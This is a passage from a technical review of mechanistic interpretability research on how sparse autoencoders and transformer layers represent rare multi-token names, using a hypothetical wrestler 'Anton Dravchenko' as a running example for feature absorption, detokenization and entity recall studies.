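A dictionary's training text may contain only a few examples of a rare name. Google DeepMind trained its Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on 4 to 8 billion tokens, so a name that occurs once in a billion tokens would have appeared about four to eight times.

Vafaii and colleagues also found that SAEs detected rare features less well even when the dictionary had room for every feature. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on synthetic data with 16,384 true features. They measured detection with F1, a score that combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for perfect detection. Four common kinds of SAE averaged between 0.33 and 0.64 over all the true features, but between 0.19 and 0.52 on the rarest quarter.

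Slow gradients may not be the only cause, since about half the features in the worst-scoring SAEs had died. The gap is avoidable. Another method, matching pursuit, scored 0.82 on the rarest quarter and 0.78 overall, and changes to the training recipe improved several of the common SAEs.

### Fragments come before names

The pieces of a rare name are usually much more common than the name itself. The table below compares them using assumed frequencies, a saving of 0.9 per occurrence, and a training text of 8 billion tokens.

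| What the feature represents | Assumed frequency | Average loss saved | Occurrences in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token "Dr" | 1 in 10,000 | $9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 800,000 |
| The token "av" | 1 in 100,000 | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 80,000 |
| The token "chenko" | 1 in 1 million | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 8,000 |
| Anton Dravchenko | 1 in 1 billion | $9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 8 |

On these numbers, a feature for "chenko" reduces loss by 1,000 times as much as one for Dravchenko. Its decoder direction would also improve 1,000 times as fast under plain gradient descent, or about 32 times as fast at the square-root rate. At 1,000 mentions per billion tokens, "chenko" is well above the threshold of roughly 80 per billion for Sonnet's largest dictionary, while Dravchenko is far below it. A dictionary of that size would probably have a feature for "chenko", the last fragment of his name, but not for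 Dravchenko himself.

A feature for a whole class of surnames does better still, because it is active on every surname in the class. The GPT-2 feature that responds to "oglu", "owsky" and "chenko" is one example. A feature for the man himself would be useful only when "chenko" completes his name, which is rare.

The table gives frequencies in text, but training depends on what the model represents at the layer the dictionary is trained on. If the model has largely replaced the fragment with a representation of the whole name by that layer, a feature for "chenko" would reduce the training loss by less than the table suggests. The man's feature could also reduce it by less if the model represents him only weakly. But a difference in the strength of the representations would have to be very large to cancel a 1,000-fold difference in frequency.

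### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts, but some of its extra features go to narrower versions of concepts that a smaller dictionary already covers, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a simple case in a Gemma Scope dictionary. One feature responded to tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another to those that begin with an uppercase "L", where a single feature for the letter would have been enough. The narrower features tend not to overlap. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) attributes this to the sparsity penalty, because an input in the overlap would activate several features at once.

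Leask and colleagues measured how much of a larger dictionary is new. They took features from larger SAEs for GPT-2 small and added them one at a time to smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the dictionary was representing the same thing twice. A feature's similarity to its nearest match in the smaller dictionary predicted fairly well whether adding it would improve the reconstruction, so they used a similarity cutoff to sort the features into new and familiar ones.

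Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 were new compared with a dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The other 879 covered concepts that the smaller dictionary had covered with at most 768 features. Doubling the size therefore mostly added new information, but at least 111 of the extra features divided concepts the smaller dictionary already covered more finely. The balance may differ in dictionaries with millions of features, but splitting still occurs at that scale, as with the San Francisco features in Sonnet's dictionaries.

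Some narrower features combine several broader ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary to express each direction as a mix of simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital "E". Across the dictionary, such mixes explained about 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the simpler directions only partly accounted for these features.

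A combined feature for a frequent name can lower the loss far more than a first feature for a rare one, even when the combined feature adds no information. Suppose a model represents Einstein as the sum of four perpendicular directions, each of length 1. Four separate features would need a total activation of 4. One feature pointing along the sum needs only 2, because the sum has length 2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined feature lowers the loss by 0.2 on every mention. If Einstein comes up once in a million tokens, the average reduction is $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per token, which is over 200 times the reduction from a first feature for Dravchenko.

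### Feature absorption

The same saving can leave gaps in a general feature. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and illustrate it with the word "short". If a dictionary has one feature for "short" and another for words that start with S, both should be active on "short". But if the "short" feature's direction also includes the direction for starting with S, the general feature can stay off. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty is lower because only one feature is active instead of two.

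In an experiment on synthetic data with four true features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the SAE's feature for the first stopped responding whenever the second was present, and its feature for the second combined both directions.

Chanin and colleagues then found a case of absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. The specific feature's direction had only about a fifth of the general feature's similarity to the direction for starting with S, but it was about five times as strongly active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect disappeared if the researchers first removed the part of the feature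 that pointed towards starting with S, so that part was responsible. They found absorption in every one of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

*Tree SAE* (2026) describes a feature for female names that stops responding to "Lily" once the dictionary has a feature for "Lily" alone. The same could happen with Ukrainian surnames. A general feature might not respond to "Shevchenko", which is common enough to have its own feature, but still respond to "Dravchenko". The general feature's failure to respond to a name would then be a side effect of that name being well known.

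Absorption could also mislead an analyst who wants to know how the model arrived at "wrestling". Suppose a feature for the token "chenko" has absorbed the direction for Ukrainian surnames. The model might guess the sport from the surname's apparent origin, but the only active feature would be labelled as a word fragment. Chanin and colleagues tested only the first letters of single tokens, so it is not known how often this happens with surnames.

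### Agreement between training runs

If rare features depend on a handful of examples, they should differ more between training runs than common ones do. Song and colleagues tested this on a real language model, Pythia-160M. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on 500 million tokens from different random starting weights, then paired features across runs to maximise average similarity. A similarity of 1 means two features have the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

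| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | ±0.280 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 | ±0.295 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | ±0.209 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | ±0.157 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | ±0.087 |

Agreement rises steadily with frequency. The differences also seem to matter for interpretation. One language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and another rated how alike the explanations were. Feature pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.28 out of 10, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.71.

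The spread within each row is wide, especially among the rarer features, so frequency does not reliably predict the result for an individual feature. This is consistent with *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*.

Having too many features for a concept can also reduce agreement. In another synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data with only 80 true ones. Each run's features matched the true ones well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. Several learned features could match the same true feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones. This may partly explain why some of the features unique to one run in the other Pythia study were active so often.

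The table provides little direct evidence about names as rare as Dravchenko's. Even its rarest features were active at least 100 times per billion tokens, whereas his name appears once per billion. In a training text of 500 million tokens, his name would more likely than not be absent.

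## How a transformer joins word fragments

A dictionary can learn a feature for Dravchenko only if the model first joins "Dr", "av" and "chenko" into a representation of the whole name. Researchers had seen parts of this process before anyone traced it in detail. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), researchers searched for MLP neurons that respond to a two-word phrase, such as "social security" or "prime factors", but not to either word next to a different one. They found many nearly perfect detectors for each of the 21 phrases they tried. They believe that early layers merge tokens by combining many neurons that each also respond to unrelated things. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes an attention head in Pythia 2.8B that moves information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to its last token.

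In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how fragments are joined, mainly in Llama2-7B, an open model with 32 layers. They found that much of the joining happens in a single early layer. Attention brings in a signal from the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the last fragment.

### Splitting words on purpose

To judge whether a model has joined some fragments correctly, one needs to know what the correct result looks like. Busigin and Pinter get around this by using words that the tokenizer keeps whole and splitting them artificially. "Poor" is a single token for Llama2-7B, but a researcher can also feed the model "po" followed by "or". Busigin and Pinter run the model on both versions and compare the vectors at the last token, late in the model. They call the resulting score canonicity:

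$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(x^{(30)}_{\text{or}},\; x^{(30)}_{\text{poor}}\right)$$

Here $x^{(30)}$ is the residual stream after Layer 30, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so Layer 30 is the second to last. They avoid the last layer because it reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

When a split has higher canonicity, the model's most likely next token is more often the same as for the whole word. The two matched 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

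Whether a model joins the fragments correctly can depend on where the word is split. After "ad|vanced", Llama2-7B predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the whole word. After "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", which would make "draft" and "diet", so it has treated the last fragment as the beginning of a new word. Similarly, "med|ian" has a canonicity of 0.92, but "media|n" has only 0.26, and its most likely continuation is "ation", as in "nation". With Dravchenko, the same failure would mean processing "chenko" as if "Dr" and "av" had not come before it.

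### Separating attention from the MLP

A failed split doesn't show which part of the model failed, because attention and the MLP both change the vector at the last token. Busigin and Pinter therefore paired splits that share one token. In each pair, one split succeeds and the other fails, and their canonicity scores differ by at least 0.30.

In 6,409 pairs, both splits end in the same token. For example, "po|or" succeeds with a canonicity of 0.91, while "err|or" fails with 0.48. The vector at "or" starts out the same in both, so any later difference must come from "po" or "err", and only attention can move that information to "or".

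In another 6,254 pairs, the splits share their first token, as with "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). Attention can read from the same "fo" in both cases. If it also copies nearly the same information, the difference must come from what the model does with "lder" or "od" at the last position.

To find the component responsible, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another. They ran the model on "po|or" and saved the output of Layer 1 attention at "or". They then ran it on "err|or", replaced the same output with the saved one, and let the run continue. By Layer 30, the vector at "or" resembled the one for "poor" instead of "error", even though the input was still "err|or".

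Across all the pairs that share a last token, the failed run's average similarity to the successful word rose from 0.44 to 0.69 after this swap. The successful split itself scored 0.91, so the swap closed about half of the gap:

$$\frac{0.69 - 0.44}{0.91 - 0.44} \approx 53\%$$

No other single component had as large an effect in these pairs. Replacing components before Layer 1 had no effect, so information from the first fragment seems to reach the last fragment at Layer 1.

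The swap also changed the model's predictions. Before the swap, the failed run's most likely next token matched the one for the successful word 3.5% of the time. The match rate rose to 27.6% after the swap, compared with 60.4% for the successful split. When Busigin and Pinter used an activation from an unrelated word instead, the match rate was only 3.9%.

Early attention also reads from the previous token in ordinary text, so the effect might have been unrelated to joining fragments. To check, Busigin and Pinter made the same swap between two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the swap closed 6.2% of the gap for two-word sequences and 50.8% for split words.

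For pairs that share a first token, the results are reversed. The Layer 1 attention output is nearly the same in both runs, with an average cosine of 0.95, and swapping it closes only 1% of the gap. Swapping the Layer 1 MLP output closes 53%. The two 53% figures come from different sets of pairs, so they are not shares of one total. Together, the results for both sets suggest that attention supplies information about the earlier fragment and the MLP combines it with the last one.

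### What attention carries

An attention head gives each position a weight, then adds up what it copies from those positions. The copied content is called the value vector:

$$\mathrm{attn}_h(t) = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_h(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{tj}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to position $j$, and $v_h(x_j)$ is the value vector that head $h$ computes there. A difference between "po|or" and "err|or" could therefore lie in where the head looks or in what it copies.

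Replacing the value vectors at the first fragment, which carry what the head copies, reproduced nearly the whole effect, while replacing the attention weights did very little. This result bears on what attribution graphs can trace. The signal is concentrated in a few heads. Replacing head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and replacing heads 24 and 28 together closed another 7%. When Busigin and Pinter replaced all three at once, they closed 39%, more than the sum of the separate effects.

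However, the heads had few positions to attend to, because the experiment's inputs contained only a start marker and two fragments. The weights could matter more in a long sentence, where a head that attended to the wrong word would have nothing useful to copy.

The heads' output is still far from a representation of the word. Its average cosine with the embedding of the whole word, the vector the model would start from if the word were a single token, is 0.053. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the similarity is weak but real. Splits also tended to succeed more often when the three heads' output pointed more strongly towards the whole word, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

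The signal also depends on the fragment it comes from. The Layer 1 attention output is nearly identical within pairs such as "fo|lder", where joining succeeds, and "fo|od", where it fails. A general signal that joining had succeeded would have to differ between the two. The output therefore seems to carry information about "fo", and success depends on how the MLP processes that information together with the last fragment.

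### Composition or lookup

An older account treats the MLP as a memory in which the model looks up whole words. It builds on Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who pointed out that one can write an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron has a key $k_i$, which determines the inputs it responds to, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the output when it is active. In the simplest lookup account, "po" and "or" together match a key for "poor", and the corresponding value is the stored word.

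Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, applied this idea to detokenization. They split single-token words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and checked whether the vector at the last fragment was closer to the original word's embedding than to any other token's. This was true for 85% of the words in at least part of their test. The rate fell to 18% when they removed the MLP outputs that themselves pointed to the original word, which came from about 5% of layers. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs made little difference.

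That drop is partly a product of the method, because Kaplan and colleagues removed the outputs that pointed to the word and then checked whether the vector still pointed to it. Their test with capital cities is better evidence. They split country names in prompts of the form "The capital of [country] is", and the model still answered correctly 88% of the time. Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, while removing those that pointed to the country lowered it to 41%. The MLPs evidently supply something the model needs in order to use the word.

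Busigin and Pinter agree that the MLP is necessary. When they removed the Layer 1 MLP's output at the last fragment, average canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing the Layer 0 MLP's had a similar effect. But they dispute that the MLP performs a lookup. When they multiplied the Layer 1 output by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4, canonicity rose smoothly until $\alpha = 1$, then declined. They argue that a discrete lookup would have produced a threshold or a step.

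This argument is weaker than it looks, because a perfect lookup could produce the same curve. Suppose that the MLP retrieves a stored vector $v$ and adds it to a residual vector $r$ of equal length, perpendicular to it. The correct result is $r + v$. If a researcher multiplies $v$ by $\alpha$, the similarity to the correct result is

$$\cos(r + \alpha v,\; r + v) = \frac{1 + \alpha}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}}$$

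This equals 0.71 at $\alpha = 0$, rises smoothly to 1 at $\alpha = 1$, and falls to 0.86 at $\alpha = 4$. Later layers make the real case more complicated, but changing the size of an output can't show how the MLP produced it. A more direct test would be to change the MLP's *input* gradually, from what it receives in "err|or" to what it receives in "po|or", and look for a sudden change in the output.

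The two accounts are also closer than the word "lookup" suggests, because neither group claims that each word has one entry that is either found or missed. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token ranked highest by the layer's combined output was not ranked highest by any single neuron. Kaplan and colleagues likewise describe a "soft" lexicon, in which several vectors combine to form a word and the same word may be stored in more than one layer.

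*Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (Peng, Chai and Søgaard, 2025) tests how much of the joining is simple addition. The study used 3,432 words that are single tokens in all six of its models and whose two halves are also tokens, such as "limit", "li" and "mit". Peng and colleagues fed each half to the model separately, added the two vectors, and fitted a single rotation to map these sums onto the vectors of the whole words. They fitted the rotation on 2,745 words and tested it on the other 687. In Gemma 2 and Aya, the rotated sum was often closest to the right word, even in late layers. In Llama 3, this worked only moderately at the input and hardly at all in later layers, unless the model had received both halves together.

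Addition captures much of the structure in some models, but Llama 3 seems to need the fragments in the same context. Addition also worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for roots such as "limit". Names may be more like roots, since the separate meanings of "Dr", "av" and "chenko" reveal nothing about Anton Dravchenko.

If a model needed a stored entry for every name, it might never form one for a man mentioned in only a few lines of its training text. If it can compose fragments by a general rule, it could give "Dravchenko" a distinctive vector without having seen the name, but it would still need to have stored the fact that he wrestles. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) applies the memory account to that kind of recall, proposing that attention heads pass on partial information about a memorised sequence, which the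 MLPs use to identify the sequence. A model could therefore compose the name by a general rule and then look up the facts.

### Words with more than two fragments

"Dravchenko" has three fragments, and the one that best distinguishes it from other surnames may be far from the end. Busigin and Pinter extended their method to words of up to six tokens, using pairs that differ only in the first token, such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion". This time they replaced the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, to find the layer at which it contained enough information to recover the successful word.

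For two-token words, this closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2. Three-token words reached 80% by Layer 5, and six-token words only one layer later, by Layer 6. Distance matters as well as length, since three-token words that differed only in the middle token reached 80% by Layer 3.

Longer words take more layers partly because the middle tokens relay information. Attention at "ic" can read from "ant", and a later layer can then read the result from "ic". Busigin and Pinter tested this by taking successful runs and replacing the vector at a middle token with the one from the failed run, where the token was the same but the word began differently. Any harm at the last token must then come from changing the information about the beginning of the word that the middle token was passing on.

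Each middle token mattered for only two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the token before it. Replacing all the middle tokens at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. These drops are larger than they may seem, because even failed splits score well above zero. In five-token words, the joint drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each middle token separately, which suggests that when one is replaced, the others partly make up for it.

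In "Dravchenko", the model would probably carry some information about "Dr" to "chenko" through "av" and some directly. An analyst who examined only "chenko" would miss the route through "av".

The model can have enough information to identify a word by Layer 2 before it has finished building the word's representation. Busigin and Pinter measure the effect of their swap at Layer 30, after later layers have processed what was swapped in. Kaplan and colleagues compared the vector at the last fragment directly with the embeddings of whole words, also in Llama2-7B, and got good matches only from about Layer 8, with a peak above 80% at Layer 15. A dictionary trained on a very early layer might therefore show the information used to build a word without having a feature for the word itself.

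### Twelve models and three ways of encoding position

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, but the number of layers the stages spanned varied with how each model represents token order. GPT-2 and OPT add a learned vector for each absolute position, such as the fifth or the fiftieth. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 use rotary encoding (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

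For eight of the models, the table gives the first layer, counted from zero, at which replacing the residual stream at the last token closed at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Total layers | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
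| Pythia-6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Neither size nor training data explains the pattern. GPT-J-6B and OPT-6.7B have similar numbers of parameters, vectors of the same length and the same tokenizer, yet one joins word fragments at Layer 1 and the other at Layer 10. GPT-J and GPT-Neo also differ, even though they learned from the same collection of text.

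Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative distance can find the previous token in one step, while a model with absolute positions must first work out which token that is. They haven't tested this explanation. Twelve models is also a small sample, especially since three of the six rotary models belong to the Pythia family and four of the five with learned positions are GPT-2 or OPT models.

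### What GPT-2's weights show

All of these experiments depend on the inputs the researchers chose. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, instead studied the smallest GPT-2 by analysing its weights. They concentrated on its first attention layer, Layer 0 in Busigin and Pinter's count, where the input at each position is simply a token embedding $e$ plus a position vector $p$. The score that decides how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ then splits into six terms. Leaving out the normalisation, they are

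$$s_{ij} = e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top + b\,e_j^\top + b\,p_j^\top$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ come from the weights of one head. The term $e_i W e_j^\top$ depends only on which two tokens are involved, so it measures a head's built-in tendency to attend from one to the other.

Kamoda and colleagues computed this term against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, the token "iens" had its highest scores with "sap" and "Al", which would form "sapiens" and "Aliens". "Einstein" had its highest score with "Albert", and the top-scoring tokens for "Jackson" included "Michael", "Peter" and "Jesse". To test whether this pattern was general, they measured how well each head's scores picked out pairs of tokens that occur together in web text. Head 7 had an average AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

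The terms that involve only positions favour nearby tokens. One term, $b\,p_j^\top$, rises steadily towards the most recent token. Another, $p_i W p_j^\top$, is wave-shaped and also peaks at nearby tokens. Their sum puts most of the attention on the last few tokens. Kamoda and colleagues found that head 7 behaved this way on real text. Head 1 didn't, because its strong tendency to attend to copies of the same token outweighed the effect of position.

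The token term matches pairs that often occur together, such as "Albert" and "Einstein". It may contribute little for a rare name, because fragments like "av" and "chenko" probably don't form such a pair. The position terms would still direct attention from "chenko" to the fragments just before it, so GPT-2 could combine the pieces of an unfamiliar name simply because they are close together.

This analysis complements the patching experiments because it explains which tokens a head attends to, while the main finding in Llama2-7B concerns what a head copies. But it covers much less of the process. It leaves out the MLP, and Kamoda and colleagues note that it doesn't explain how a model avoids joining a whole word to the one before it.

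They also suggest that the first layer of a 12-layer model may capture the main mechanism. Results from larger versions of GPT-2 give some reason to doubt this. Busigin and Pinter tested versions with 36 and 48 layers, and in both, replacing the entire residual stream at the last token after Layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. Most of the joining in these larger versions happens later, though the smallest version could differ.

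### Predicting success from an early layer

If the early layers largely determine whether a word comes together, it should be possible to predict the outcome there. Busigin and Pinter ranked splits by canonicity and kept the top and bottom fifths. They averaged the early-layer vectors in each group, $\mu_{\text{successful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{failed}}$, and took the direction from one average to the other:

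$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

A new split's score is how far its vector extends along $\hat d$. At Layer 2 of Llama2-7B, these scores separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words. When the researchers placed the words in Wikipedia sentences and refitted the direction, the AUROC was 0.97. The direction fitted on isolated words also worked on unfamiliar words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91. Shuffling the labels reduced the AUROC to chance.

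Leaving out the middle 60% of splits made the task easier, and AUROC for isolated words ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 across the twelve models. Even so, before a model produces any text, a probe of this kind could in principle warn an analyst that the model has failed to join a word's fragments. The analyst would need to know that the probe also works on words the tokenizer always splits, which Busigin and Pinter didn't test.

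### Names without a single-token form

These results may not apply to real names. In training, Llama2-7B would almost always have received "poor" as one token, so "po|or" is an unfamiliar split of a familiar word. "Dravchenko" is an unfamiliar word that the tokenizer always splits the same way. That consistency might make the pieces easier to join, but the name appeared very rarely in training, and the model has no single-token version of it from which to learn what the result should be.

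A low canonicity score might not mean the model has failed. Busigin and Pinter point out that a model could represent a word differently from its single-token form and later layers could still use it. That would count as a partial failure under canonicity, and such alternatives might be common for names.

Canonicity compares a split word with its single-token form, so it can't score a rare name like "Dravchenko", which doesn't have one. Researchers have therefore had to study real multi-token names by other means. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that the method excludes rare words, technical terms and proper names, for which joining arguably matters most, and they leave open whether the same two stages apply to these words.

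## How real multi-token names are represented

Researchers who study real multi-token names usually examine the vector at the last name token ("chenko" in "Dravchenko") to find out what it contains. It could contain the spelling, meaning the tokens "Dr", "av" and "chenko" in order. It could also contain the identity of the person the text refers to, which should stay the same when an article shortens his name to "A. Dravchenko" and differ for a cousin with the same surname. Finally, it could contain facts about him, such as his sport. A vector may contain one of these without the others. For example, it might lead to the answer "wrestling" without containing anything that separates Dravchenko from other Ukrainian wrestlers.

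### Looking up an athlete's sport

*Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, which is almost the same question as in the Dravchenko example. The team used 1,500 real athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, and kept only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with an example about golf, to show that the answer should be a sport without favouring any of the three.

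The team removed or simplified parts of the model and checked whether it still gave the right sport. They found that attention in Layers 0 and 1 combines the name's tokens at the last token of the name. The MLPs in Layers 2 to 6 then transform the result until a linear classifier can read the sport from it. Later attention heads, the most important of them in Layer 16, copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

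The team built the classifier by combining that Layer 16 head with the weights that produce the model's output. It got 98% of the athletes right from the vector at the last name token just before Layer 16, and about 90% by Layer 6. Guessing among three sports would get about a third right. The team then deleted all the text before the name and removed attention from Layer 2 onwards. Accuracy was still 85% at Layer 6 and rose to 94% at later layers. If Pythia had stored Dravchenko's sport, it would probably retrieve it at "chenko" whether or not the sentence was about sport.

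How the athletes were selected limits what we can conclude about obscure people. Google DeepMind's team point out that if the model had guessed at random for a thousand athletes it didn't know, about a third could have entered the dataset by luck. They set the 50% threshold to reduce this problem. The threshold removes hesitant guesses, but it doesn't remove confident guesses based on the kind of surname.

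### Combining a first name and a surname

Many people are called Michael and many are called Jordan, so a model needs both names to recall that Michael Jordan played basketball. Adding up the evidence from each name can't isolate the pair. Suppose that a neuron's input is $a(\text{first}) + b(\text{last})$, with one number for the first name and one for the surname. Then

$$\begin{aligned}&[a(\text{Michael}) + b(\text{Jordan})] + [a(\text{Tim}) + b(\text{Duncan})] \\ &= [a(\text{Michael}) + b(\text{Duncan})] + [a(\text{Tim}) + b(\text{Jordan})]\end{aligned}$$

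If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, another basketball player, both push the neuron above its threshold, then Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan must do so too.

For athletes with two-token names, the MLPs start from almost exactly this kind of sum. Google DeepMind's team replaced everything before Layer 2 with the sum of a fixed vector for the first name and another for the surname. The MLPs in Layers 2 to 6 still produced the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes, so they must combine the two names nonlinearly. The team also compared real names with recombined ones, on a scale where 0% is purely additive and 100% has no additive structure. The outputs of most of these MLPs scored 60% to 70%. The residual stream, which also keeps what earlier layers wrote, scored only about 50% after Layer 6, so much of the vector at "Jordan" still came from "Michael" and "Jordan" separately.

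The evidence is against the simplest nonlinear mechanism, in which each of a set of neurons detects a full name and supplies every fact about its bearer. The team found nine facts that the model could recall about Michael Jordan and disabled neurons one at a time. The neurons that mattered for one fact mostly differed from those that mattered for another. Cutting the connections between the MLPs also hurt performance, which suggests that later layers build on what earlier ones compute. One neuron in Layer 5 responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes, but it tracked the sport, not any one player.

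Joining the tokens of a name broadly resembles joining word fragments, with early attention gathering the pieces and MLPs combining them. The same attention head can gather the pieces of both names and words, as in the GPT-2 weights that Kamoda and colleagues analysed.

A first name and a surname are each informative on their own, unlike the fragments "po" and "or" in "poor". Those fragments contribute nothing to the word's meaning separately, so a model loses little by discarding them, but it must join them to read the word. "Anton" suggests a man and "Dravchenko" suggests Ukrainian origins, even if the model has never seen the two together, so a model that doesn't recognise "Anton Dravchenko" still has enough information to guess his sport. To recognise the full name, the model must both assemble the surname from three fragments and combine it with "Anton". The athlete study did not separate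 these steps.

### Whether the spelling survives

In 2024, Kaplan and colleagues tested whether a model can write out a whole word from the vector at the word's last token. They used words from Wikipedia that the tokenizer itself splits, each with the 100 tokens before it. They then put the vector in place of the word in a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. With vectors from Layers 5 to 7, Llama2-7B wrote out the complete word in up to 64% of cases. It succeeded from at least one layer for 77.4% of the words. Wikipedia text contains many names, but these figures combine them with other words.

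The vectors also work as replacements for the words. Kaplan and colleagues turned them into new vocabulary entries and briefly trained those entries, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The model then correctly predicted 51.9% of all tokens in the Wikipedia text, compared with 52.2% before the change. Accuracy was 47.3% when each new entry started as the average of the fragments' embeddings, so the joined vector evidently contains something that the average lacks.

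*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary text. Each probe used the vector at one position in Llama-2-7b to predict the token there, the next token, or one of the three before it. They then tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". At the last token of the subject, the probes' accuracy for the current and earlier tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. The same drop occurred at the last token of Wikipedia words split into several tokens. In the factual prompts, it did not occur at other tokens, including earlier ones in the same name.

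Both results can be true if the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name and can still produce the spelling from that representation. A model can write "Paris" after reading "the capital of France", even though the tokens of "Paris" are not in the text. A linear probe detects a token like "Star" by the trace it usually leaves, so it would fail once the model has converted "Star Wars" into a representation of the film, even though the model could still spell the name. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

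The drop also does not reliably show whether a model has joined the tokens of a particular name. Feucht and colleagues turned the drop into a score and used that score to divide Wikipedia articles into units. For Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the extracted units were names or split words, but the method found under 2% of the split words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the extracted units were names or split words.

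### Regenerating whole names

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, ran the most direct test of spelling on names. They used a standard collection of news text in which people had already marked every name. The tokenizer of the Pythia models splits 87% of the names in its test set, and the median name has three tokens. The researchers ran each sentence through a model, saved the vector $z_\ell$ at the last name token after layer $\ell$, and gave the model that vector as input in a fresh run. They also added a second vector, $\theta_\ell$, which acts as an instruction to write out the name. Training chose $\theta_\ell$ to make the correct names as likely as possible:

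$$\theta_\ell = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{\text{names}} \log p\left(\text{name} \mid z_\ell,\, \theta\right)$$

The model's own weights stayed fixed, and $\theta_\ell$ was the same for every name, so $\theta_\ell$ could not determine which name to write. That information had to come from $z_\ell$ and from what the model had already learned.

The best models, Pythia-6.9B and Microsoft's Phi-2 and Phi-3, reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, and vectors from middle layers worked best. As a control, Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token sequences and trained new instruction vectors for Phi-2, which reproduced only 9% of the sequences. A vector therefore does not usually preserve the last few tokens in a form the model can write out. The model seems to reproduce names more often because it has learned them as units.

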